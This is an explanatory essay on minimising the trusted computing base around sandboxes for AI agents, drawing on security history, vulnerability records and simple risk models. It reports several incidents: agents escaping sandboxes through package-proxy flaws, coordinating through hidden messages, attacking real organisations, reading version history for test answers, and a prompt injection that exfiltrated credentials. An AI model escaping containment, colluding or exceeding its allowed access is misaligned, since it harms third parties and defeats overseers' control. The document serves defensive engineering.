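# Minimising the trusted computing base around environments where AI agents run

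## What a sandbox has to trust

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks over many steps. Many agents write and run code, which operators usually keep in a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates the code from the rest of the machine and from the network. A sandbox is secure only if certain parts of the system work as intended. Computer scientists call these parts the trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of all the hardware, software and configuration whose failure would break a stated security property. The concept comes from military computing in the 1970s. It matters for AI agents because operators can choose, within limits, which parts their sandboxes depend on.

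### Where an agent's commands run

A coding agent might be asked to fix a bug in a company's billing program. The model produces text, and a program around the model extracts the commands, runs them in the sandbox and returns the results. The model then produces the next command. The agent reads the source files, changes some lines and starts the tests this way. The tests may need a library that the sandbox lacks. Libraries come as packages from public collections on the internet, but the company does not want to connect the sandbox to the internet, so it runs a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages for sandboxes.

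Every command eventually runs as a process (a running program) on a physical machine. The kernel, the core of that machine's operating system, controls memory, devices and processes. To open a file or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. System calls are therefore a natural place for security checks, and the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* uses them as its first example of requests that an operating system authorises.

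The billing agent's sandbox is a container, which is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the machine but still use the physical machine's kernel, called the host kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor is software that uses processor features to run virtual machines in isolation from one another.

Commercial products use both designs. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in containers with an extra protective layer called gVisor. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's computer inside a sandbox that the operating system provides. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

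### Why operators want a boundary

The boundary is the set of mechanisms meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside its sandbox except in permitted ways. Operators want one even when the model generally behaves well, and the simplest reason is that it can still make mistakes. The billing agent, for example, might delete the wrong folder. According to Anthropic, less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make such obvious mistakes.

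More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic reports that Claude models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox to complete a task and looked through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

An agent may also follow hostile instructions. It reads files, web pages and package descriptions, and an attacker can plant text in any of them that the model may mistake for part of its task. This is called prompt injection. Hostile instructions can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but contained an order to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.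 Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped this, since the order appeared to come from the user.

Training and supervision make such events rarer but don't rule them out. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. An automatic check that Anthropic built to relieve them catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. The protection a boundary gives does not depend on the cause of the trouble. For example, if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside it can send them out.

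Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy called for this kind of engineering in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), years before products like these existed. They were worried about testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities at or above human level. Developers have to test such a system to learn what it can do, but the test may be unsafe if the system can find new security flaws. They asked for a containment system that blocks unintended channels in and out, protects logs from tampering, raises an alarm when the AGI explores places it should not, and lets developers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. No software of the time met all their requirements, but they thought that layers of existing tools could go a considerable way.

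### The reference monitor

The analysis of what such a boundary depends on is much older. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on the problem. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run arbitrary programs. A company with a coding agent is in a similar position, because the agent also has legitimate access and runs programs that nobody has reviewed.

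The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. In the billing example, the programs are the processes in the container, and the host kernel does the checking when they make system calls. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or its checks are worthless. The system must always invoke it, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests that can be shown to be complete, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

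Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, except while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. If the operating system counted as the reference monitor during that time, it failed the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. The report also gave little weight to trial attacks by expert teams, since they can reveal flaws but leave the state of the system unknown when they find none.

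### Two design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Engineers say this of all software, but Saltzer and Schroeder had a reason specific to security. Ordinary use reveals most faults, but not those that allow unauthorised access. Someone complains within the hour if a billing agent cannot install a package, but nobody notices if its container can also read another customer's files, because no ordinary task tries to. Finding such faults takes methods such as line-by-line inspection, which succeeds only on small designs.

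Least privilege, another of the eight, requires that each program and each user have only the access the job needs. The billing agent needs the source files and the package proxy, but not the customer database or administrator rights on the host. Economy of mechanism makes a boundary failure less likely, while least privilege reduces the damage one can do. Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, the designer begins with no access and adds permissions one at a time, so that a forgotten entry leads to a refusal instead of a leak.

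### The trusted computing base

Seven years after Anderson's report, *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined the TCB as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system and described it as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. Nibaldi, who worked at MITRE, a US government research contractor, advised designers to keep any operation not strictly related to security out of the TCB and to make full use of the hardware's protection features. Designers could include other software for speed, but Nibaldi discouraged it.

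The term became standard through the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a scheme for grading the security of computers. Most people called it the Orange Book. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a participant's memoir, Schaefer traces the name to the drafts' covers, which went from powder blue in May 1982 to orange in August 1983. The department revised the criteria in 1985 and cancelled them in October 2002, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced them.

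The Orange Book defines a trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms in a system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The definition does not mention size. The drafters wanted to grade ordinary commercial systems as well as those with a small security core, so the term had to cover whatever enforces the policy, even if that is the entire operating system. The book includes simplicity only as advice that a TCB should be as simple as its functions allow. By this definition, every system that enforces a policy has a TCB, but TCBs differ in size and in how much is known about them.

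*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) brings the emphasis back to smallness. It describes the TCB as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. It adds that a failure outside the TCB may make the system refuse access it should have granted, but must not make it grant access it should have refused. For instance, if the package proxy's disk fails, the billing agent can't get its library, but nothing worse happens.

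Lampson's later essay *Computer Security in the Real World* widened the definition of the TCB again to include setup information: the accounts, permissions, lists of trusted machines and other settings that control what the code does. Programmers write code once, but setup differs at every installation, and less skilled people usually do it from poor documentation. Lampson therefore expects it to be wrong most of the time. Under this definition, a container's list of shared folders is part of the TCB, as the kernel is.

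### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, calling a component trusted means only that the system's security depends on it, not that it deserves that trust. The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definitions, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Heiser (2008), in lecture notes on operating systems, makes the same point about the TCB, which is trusted by definition but may not be trustworthy.

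The company in the example trusts its host kernel from the moment it starts the container, even if no one there has thought about it. Part of the evidence for whether the kernel is trustworthy is its record of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can lead to a security failure. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone exploits it, so the catalogue won't list it. For their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues found recent CVEs for both operating-system sandboxes and leading virtual machine products, and judged that neither kind of tool was enough on its own.

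### One sandbox, two lists

The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) states that a system "must be trusted for something" rather than in general, and the contents of the TCB depend on what the system is trusted for. Lampson shows this with an office network. If the policy is only that the machines may use no internet service except the web and that no incoming connections are allowed, the TCB is the firewall, which filters traffic between the office and the internet. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the TCB also includes the browser on every machine, with its settings.

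The same exercise works for the billing agent. Its container runs on a host machine, and a separate firewall lets that host send traffic only to the package proxy. The proxy runs on a third machine, which has an internet connection. The company wants two properties: code in the sandbox cannot take over the host, and it cannot reach the internet except by having the proxy fetch packages.

| Component | In the TCB for "cannot take over the host"? | In the TCB for "cannot reach the internet"? |
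|---|---|---|
| Host processor, memory and firmware | Yes | No |
| Host kernel | Yes | No |
| Container software and its settings, such as shared folders | Yes | No |
| Host programs with administrator rights that process the container's output | Yes | No |
| Firewall, with its rules | No | Yes |
| Package proxy, with its operating system and settings | No | Yes |
| Any other reachable service that has an internet connection | No | Yes |

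We can check an entry by assuming that the component fails completely and seeing whether the property still holds. If the host kernel fails and code from the sandbox takes control of the host, the first property is lost, but the second still holds because the firewall still passes traffic only to the proxy. If an attacker controls the proxy, the second property is lost because the attacker can use the proxy's internet connection. The attacker can also send malicious packages into the container, but this leaves the host no worse off because the agent could already run any code there.

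Small changes in layout change which components are on each list. Many operators enforce the network rule in the host kernel instead of a separate firewall, which puts the kernel on both lists. If the host installs its own updates from the same package proxy, an attacker who controls the proxy can put code on the host, so the proxy joins the first list. If administrators have another network connection that bypasses the firewall, the host kernel joins the second list. A description of the container doesn't show any of these differences. Lampson remarks that working out what belongs to a TCB is generally not easy, even for policies as simple as these.

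A flaw in Claude Cowork, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, shows that one kind of property can fail while the other holds. The product's network filter permitted traffic to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. Through that service, a user's files could end up in an outsider's account. The virtual machine worked throughout, and a property such as "cannot take over the computer" was never at risk. The property "the files stay here" failed, and its TCB included the filter and the rule that someone had written for it. Lampson warns in his essay that programs that sandboxed code can reach have to be "paranoid" about the requests they receive, and that this is hard to get right. In Anthropic's own comparison across its products, the hypervisor and gVisor had been dependable, while the filter the company had built itself had failed. This is one company's experience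 with a handful of components, and it doesn't establish whether the older parts held up because they were small, because they were well tested, or because attackers had an easier way out.

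## The argument for relying on little code

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted small protection mechanisms because people can inspect them line by line. AI attackers can inspect them too, and much faster, which makes the advice more urgent. The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi reasons that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and use, then unnecessary attack surface (the parts of a component that an attacker can send input to) becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* builds on his remark. It argues that companies can no longer put off removing old software and excess permissions, as they did for years because the chance that these would matter on any given day was low.

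The argument has four premises:

1. A flaw in any component of the TCB can break the security property.
2. More code and more features bring more flaws.
3. A capable attacker finds a substantial share of the flaws it can reach.
4. Designers can remove code from the TCB without moving an equal risk elsewhere.

If all four hold, an operator who takes code out of the TCB makes an escape less likely. Each of them has serious critics.

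### Premise 1: any flaw can break the property

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of the TCB. The word "can" matters because many flaws only crash a program, and others are in code the agent cannot reach.

Critics reply that many agents do harm without any flaw in the code around them. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. In a more serious case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations (Willison, 2026). The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. A smaller hypervisor would not have prevented these attacks.

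Lampson's wider definition of the TCB partly answers this because it includes settings and permissions, so the premise holds for a wrong setting as much as for a programming error. But it also changes what an operator has to minimise. Counting only lines of code misses the open network connection, so the case for a small TCB also has to cover permissions, settings and reachable services.

### Premise 2: more code, more flaws

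Lie (2005), in a short talk at a security conference, gave four reasons a small TCB can be made safer. People can audit it more easily, many analysis tools slow down exponentially as code grows, hardening it takes less work, and programmers can realistically rewrite it in a safer language. Lie proposed moving the security-critical part of an application onto a minimal operating system of about 10,000 lines. This operating system and the software beneath it came to tens of thousands of lines instead of millions. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), guidance from the US standards institute, adds that complex designs leave engineers less certain of how the system behaves, which leads to errors.

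The features a system includes matter as well as its number of lines of code. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The firm blamed the size of the attack surface and said that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds to it.

Anthropic's experience points against this argument. Its hypervisors and gVisor held, while a filter it had written itself failed. Anthropic now advises others to be wary of custom components, because established ones have survived far more attacks than anything a company will build. The advice is sound, but it concerns age and testing more than size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new program of 5,000 lines has one serious flaw per 1,000 lines, and an old one of 500,000 lines has one per 100,000.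 A company that replaces the old program with the new one removes 99% of the code but still has five serious flaws. The premise that less code means fewer flaws therefore needs the condition "other things equal", and vulnerability records are needed to determine how often that condition is met.

*The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, gives a milder example. Brockman asked an AI agent to check a simple, static personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Many were probably harmless on their own. The ones he names were an insecure version of a code library, an unencrypted connection and missing protection against forged email. Most of the problems were outside the site's own small amount of content. The agent fixed some of them by removing the library and moving the site off one of its two hosting providers.

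### Premise 3: what a capable attacker finds

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The agents escaped by exploiting several zero-days in the package proxy that they were allowed to use from inside the sandbox.

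The same account gives a rough indication of what share of flaws an attacker might find. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each the agent must exploit a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, so they had solved 700 (78%) at least once. This does not directly measure the share of flaws an agent would find in a real boundary, because the test's makers built tasks around vulnerabilities they had in mind, and a task counts as solved if any model succeeded in any attempt. But it does make a share of a few per cent look too low to use for planning.

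Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, draws a different lesson. He believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have made this kind of escape in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is evidence of weak software but little evidence of strong attackers, and ordinary good practice would achieve a lot. The argument for less code depends less on whether he is right, because less code leaves fewer flaws for any attacker to find, however skilled.

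Brockman's more hopeful objection is that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and that OpenAI is training models to write more secure code. If defenders stay ahead, attackers will find few flaws in programs of any size. But a repair protects a system only once someone installs it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy in early July, it left in place a kernel vulnerability that had been in the public catalogue for weeks. The repairs OpenAI did make were not enough either. According to its timeline, the agents got back onto the internet on July 8, the same day the rebuild was completed.

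Large size can also hinder attackers, because their analysis tools slow down on big programs just as defenders' tools do. But an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender needs to find nearly all of them.

### Premise 4: removing risk or moving it

Software moved out of the TCB usually still has to run somewhere, so the move can relocate complexity without improving security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an improvement: the code must have fewer privileges in its new place, and something must check its interactions with the core.

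Anthropic moved some of Claude Cowork's code out of its virtual machine for practical reasons, although this is the less safe direction. The programs that connect Claude to other local software at first ran inside the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and broke when the machine was updated. Some also needed to work with programs on the user's computer anyway. Anthropic now runs them directly on that computer and treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, which makes the virtual machine simpler.

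In the billing example, the company could drop the package proxy by installing the libraries in the container before the agent starts. A malicious package could still get in when someone downloads the libraries. But the agent could no longer send anything to a machine with an internet connection, which would remove most of the risk that it reaches the internet.

Moving trust into hardware is harder to judge. *Airlock* (2026) proposes running the controls over an agent in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor, so that the rules still apply and the logs stay intact after an agent has taken over the host. This removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB. Every sandbox already depends on the processor, but this design also relies on protective processor features that ordinary sandboxes do not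 need. Unmitigated Risk expresses scepticism about these features in cloud data centres, where the provider has physical access to every machine and customers share hardware that can leak information between them.

The same author adds that after an operator has reduced the TCB to a small program, someone must be able to prove that this program is the one running. An attacker who replaces it with a lookalike can do everything the original could, however short the original was.

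### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the premises work together. Suppose the TCB has *L* lines of code with an average of *d* serious, reachable flaws per line, and the attacker finds a share *f* of them. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is *f·d·L*. If flaws occur independently of one another, the chance that there are none is exp(−*f·d·L*), so the chance of at least one is

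1 − exp(−*f·d·L*).

All the values below are invented. In the table, *d* is one flaw per 100,000 lines, so a TCB of 50,000 lines has half a flaw on average and one of 1,000,000 lines has ten.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds (*f*) | Chance of a usable flaw, 50,000 lines | Chance of a usable flaw, 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | nearly 100% |

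Against the weakest attacker, even the large TCB holds nine times in ten, which may be why so many organisations have tolerated one. Against the middle attacker, a TCB's size determines whether it is likely to hold. The strongest attacker almost certainly defeats the large TCB and has a 39% chance of defeating the small one, which few operators would accept. To bring that chance back to 5% by size alone, they would have to cut the code to about 5,000 lines.

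The other way is to lower *d*, through review, safer languages or mathematical proofs of correctness. Brockman's hope also depends on lowering *d*. If defenders repair nine flaws in ten before the strongest attacker looks, the chances fall back to 5% and 63%, as in the middle row. In this example, better repair therefore restores the conditions in which size matters most.

The formula uses the same *d* for old and new code, a simplification that the comparison with Anthropic's filter shows to be unsafe. Its *f* also has to represent what all the attackers find between them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the package proxy, including ways to reach the internet. An operator with thousands of sandboxes should therefore count what the whole group can find, because all the agents may be able to use what one of them discovers.

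### Routes and layers

The formula treats the TCB as one block of code, but real boundaries have several parts, and the effect of improving one depends on how they are arranged. Some parts are alternative routes, so an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Others are successive layers, which the attacker must defeat in turn.

In the billing example, the agent could reach the internet if either the firewall or the package proxy failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small firewall has a 5% chance of failing, the much larger proxy has a 60% chance, and the two fail independently. The chance that both hold is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, so the chance of an escape is 62%. Halving the firewall's chance of failing would lower the chance of an escape to 61%, while halving the proxy's would lower it to about 34%.

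This is a problem for anyone who minimises whichever parts are easiest. Luta Security, a consultancy, observed that a single vulnerable package proxy stood between OpenAI's model and the internet. A smaller hypervisor under each sandbox would not have closed that route. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, likewise traced the whole escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed.

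When an attacker has to get through successive layers, the layers' chances of failing multiply. The company could add a filter behind the proxy that lets the proxy contact only the public package collections. If the filter has a 10% chance of failing, the attacker's chance of getting through both is 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%, and the total for the two routes falls from 62% to about 11%, even though the proxy is as large and as flawed as before. Adding a second layer in front of the firewall instead would have barely reduced the total, because the attacker could still go through the proxy.

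This way of building a boundary is called defence in depth, and it uses several independent layers, all of which must fail before harm occurs. It overlaps with the idea of a small TCB, though people often present the two as alternatives. With the filter in place, the proxy can fail completely and the agent still has no general access to the internet. The proxy is therefore no longer part of the TCB, even though its code is no shorter. Only what the layers share remains in the TCB.

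### Shared code and shared credentials

The 11% figure assumes that a successful attack on the proxy doesn't help the attacker get past the filter. Suppose that half of such attacks also reveal a password that opens the filter. The filter then fails in 55% of the cases where the proxy has failed, the attacker has a 33% chance of getting through both, and the total rises to 36%. If every successful attack on the proxy reveals the password, the filter adds no protection and the total is 62% again.

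If two layers of protection share code, such as a kernel, one flaw in that code may defeat both. NIST calls this common mode failure, in which a single event makes equivalent parts fail in the same way, and recommends diversity as the remedy. It also says that each part's trustworthiness should depend as little as possible on other parts. Two products from different makers may still fall short of this if both accept the same administrator account.

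Each of OpenAI's sandboxes was meant to isolate its agent from the others, but the sandboxes shared a package proxy that the agents could all write to, so the agents were no longer isolated. Later in July, the agents gained administrator access to the research cluster that supported the company's virtual machine environments, after which the number of separate virtual machines no longer mattered.

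Security layers are also code, and one can interfere with another. Willison describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's tests of the automatic check in Claude Code that approves or refuses commands. In a few runs, the check let a malicious program start. Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but the check refused the command.

Defence in depth conflicts with minimisation here because each extra layer adds software, settings and accounts. A layer that runs with high privileges on the host may also give an attacker a new way to break the property it was meant to protect. An extra layer is worth having when the attacker must defeat it in addition to the others, it shares little with them, and its failure gives the attacker nothing new.

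### Whether monitoring matters more

Another approach puts most of its effort into detecting problems. Alignment researchers at Anthropic have proposed many largely independent defences, including audits of a model's internal workings, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. These measures probably have less in common with a sandbox than a second sandbox would, so they make good additional layers.

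The July incident is a strong example for this school. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is useful warning for an attack that lasted weeks. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important it was.

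In the model, monitoring lowers *f* by giving the attacker less time to look for flaws, but it does not change the number of flaws. It works best against agents that make many visible attempts, and worst when the first attempt succeeds and the damage is immediate.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes the opposite position. Its proposed system, Trinity, places trust in a few small programs that contain no AI model. They read each requested action, check it against a policy, track where sensitive data may go, carry out permitted actions and keep a log. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control the model that plans the work, so it does not need to recognise the attack. However, someone must write down in advance what to permit, and a policy that permits too much will let a harmful action through undetected.

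The two approaches conflict most directly over visibility. Many companies install intrusion-detection software on their computers. Anthropic reports that the virtual machine confining the agent in Claude Cowork also blocks this software, so security teams see only one opaque process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. An operator who gives the monitoring software access to the virtual machine can see more of what happens inside, but must also defend a new connection across the boundary.

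Elsewhere each approach needs the other. A log can't be trusted if the agent can edit it, so a monitor has its own TCB, which is easier to protect if it is small. This is why *Airlock* combines a small TCB with protected logs. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a practitioner's response to the incident, finds no single measure sufficient and recommends some from each approach: no shared kernel for untrusted code, narrowly limited credentials, quick repairs, and monitoring of everything.

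### Whether containment can keep up

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises and doubts that better sandboxes can solve the problem. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because in six months the agents will be much more capable and, with the same motives, will try their hardest to find new holes. Cotra wants developers and governments to agree on standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests.

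The model supports the first part of this. As *f* approaches 1, the small TCB's advantage shrinks from 5% against 63% to 39% against nearly 100%. The situation can get worse still if a stronger attacker finds uses for flaws that nobody had counted as serious, which raises *d*. No fixed amount of hardening is enough if the attacker keeps improving and flaws remain in the code. But this is an argument against relying on containment alone, and proponents of a small TCB do not have to claim that containment is sufficient. OpenAI does not claim this either. The plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes alignment, monitoring and incident response alongside containment.

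Improving a model's behaviour can greatly reduce the risk of escape. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. Few operators could shrink their code by that factor. An escape requires both an attempt and a usable flaw, so reducing attempts multiplies the benefit of reducing flaws.

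Better behaviour alone offers limited protection when agents run many times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one run in 100 includes an attempt to break out, and that better training and instructions reduce this to one in 10,000. An operator who carries out 100,000 runs should still expect about ten attempts. If a usable flaw exists and the agents are capable enough to find it, ten attempts may be enough for one to succeed. Hostile instructions in a web page or a package can also restore a motive to break out that training removed. Cotra's remedy and a smaller TCB compete mainly for money and engineers' time, so an operator who has to divide these needs to know how much a smaller TCB improves safety in practice.

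## What vulnerability records show about small and large software

Most of the public evidence on whether small software is safer comes from vulnerability records: the CVE catalogue, vendors' advisories and lists of flaws that attackers have exploited. These records are easy to misread. A product may have few entries because it has few flaws or because few people have looked for them.

### Vulnerability density

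Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, usually per thousand lines. It corresponds to *d* in the flaw-count model, although *d* includes only serious, reachable flaws.

Researchers have better estimates for ordinary programming faults, most of which have no effect on security. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites one study that found an average of six faults per thousand lines and 0.5 to 1 in the best case, and another that found 1 to 3. Even at 0.5 faults per thousand lines, the 26 million lines of Linux in 2018 would contain about 13,000 faults. At the same density, seL4, a kernel of about 9,000 lines, would have had four or five if its developers had not proved its code correct.

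Nobody can count all the vulnerabilities in a large program. A density based on CVEs includes only those that someone has found and published:

observed density = true density × share found × share of those published.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program of 1,000,000 lines has 100 vulnerabilities and one of 50,000 lines has 20. Researchers have found and published 50 of the flaws in the large program as CVEs, but only one in the small program. The small program then looks more than twice as good, with 0.02 CVEs per thousand lines against 0.05, although it has four times as many vulnerabilities per line.

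### Artifactory's summer

Artifactory is the commercial package proxy through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026. Its record shows how much the number of reported flaws depends on how closely people look for them. The advisories of its maker, JFrog, list 20 CVEs from December 2021 to early January 2026, about five a year, and another 43 from the 33 days between July 27 and August 28, 2026, nearly a hundred times the earlier rate. Many of the new entries apply to all earlier versions, so those flaws had existed for some time before anyone reported them.

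OpenAI's models found some of the first batch. According to Willison, the release notes for version 7.161.15 credit OpenAI with eight CVEs. JFrog's table has 13 entries for July 27, but earlier releases had fixed four of them. Some of the July flaws let a user with an ordinary account become an administrator, and others let such a user write files in the wrong place or make the server contact addresses it should not. NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch government's cyber security centre, rated at least four of the July flaws 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

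JFrog disclosed the worst flaw, CVE-2026-82329, a month later, on August 28. It warned that anyone who could reach a server over the network might become its administrator without an account, even in the default configuration. MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), lists a severity score of 9.8. Five days after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

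*U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reported that CISA added another of the summer's Artifactory flaws in late August. CISA added two more on September 11. Attackers had therefore used at least four of the 43 flaws within about six weeks of the earlier advisories, which appeared in July.

### Other reasons that counts mislead

Organisations follow different rules for reporting flaws. The Linux kernel's developers have issued their own CVEs since February 2024. They assign one to almost any fix that might affect security, which produces thousands of entries a year, because a fault in a kernel can usually affect security in some way. JFrog also issues its own CVEs, but decides for itself which flaws deserve one and when to publish it. Some other developers fix flaws without publishing anything. Changes in the number of Linux CVEs across 2024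 therefore reflect the new reporting rules as well as changes in the software.

Closed source code is another obstacle. Anyone can read the source code of Linux or Firecracker, search it for flaws and count its lines, but outsiders cannot see all of Artifactory's. They therefore cannot calculate its vulnerabilities per line of code, and for years fewer people were able to find its flaws. Keeping source code closed gives less protection than it used to, since AI models can also analyse programs without it.

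Severity ratings help a little, but they depend on who assigns them and what that person assumes about the attacker. JFrog rated one of the exploited flaws, CVE-2026-66384, only medium, and CISA listed it as exploited no more than 16 days after JFrog published it. In most of its scores for the July flaws, the Dutch centre assumed that the attacker needs an account with limited rights, which lowers the score. An agent with a login for the package proxy already has such an account, so these flaws are more serious for its operator than the scores suggest.

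Vulnerability counts also include flaws that an agent cannot reach. Much of Linux consists of drivers for particular devices, and a flaw in a driver does not weaken a sandbox on a host that lacks the device. Ideally, an operator would divide the number of reachable flaws by the amount of reachable code, but no public catalogue gives either figure.

### Six products compared

Comparing individual flaws avoids some of these problems. The table covers software that operators use in sandboxes or connect to them. Firecracker and QEMU are both virtual machine monitors (VMMs), programs on the host that set up a virtual machine and imitate its disks, network cards and other devices. Amazon built Firecracker to be small, while QEMU can imitate a wide range of machines. Both can use KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that serves as a hypervisor. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself, so fewer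 reach the host kernel.

The Firecracker entry comes from *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a bulletin from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The gVisor entry comes from stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, which collects CVE descriptions. Firecracker's designers published the sizes of Firecracker and QEMU in 2020.

| Software | Lines of code | A serious flaw on record | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | About 50,000 (2020) | CVE-2026-5747, April 2026 | An administrator inside the virtual machine crashes the VMM or perhaps runs code on the host, if an optional feature is on |
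| gVisor | — | CVE-2026-95702, October 2026 | Code in the container takes over gVisor's main process, which the host still confines |
| KVM | Part of Linux | CVE-2021-29657, 2021 | Code in a virtual machine takes over the host, on some machines with AMD processors |
| QEMU | About 1.4 million (2020) | CVE-2015-3456, May 2015 | Code in a virtual machine runs on the host |
| Linux kernel | 26 million (2018) | CVE-2026-31554, 2026 | An ordinary program gains administrator rights |
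| JFrog Artifactory | — | CVE-2026-82329, August 2026 | Anyone who can reach the server becomes its administrator |

Every product in the table has had a serious flaw, so small size does not guarantee safety. However, the Linux and Artifactory flaws gave an attacker full control of the component at once, while the flaws in Firecracker and gVisor left the attacker with more to do. According to AWS, running code on the host through Firecracker required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and no AWS service was affected. An attacker who took over gVisor's process still faced the limits that the host's Linux kernel places on it.

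Several of the flaws are in features that not every user needs. The Firecracker flaw affects an optional way of connecting emulated devices, and the default way is unaffected. The QEMU flaw was in an emulated floppy disk drive, which almost no one needed in 2015. Ten of Artifactory's 43 summer entries each name a different kind of package or repository, including Docker, NuGet, Terraform and Cargo. A company whose agents use only Python packages needs none of the ten. Some of these flaws matter only if an administrator has set up that kind of repository, but the company still has to install the code and keep it up to date.

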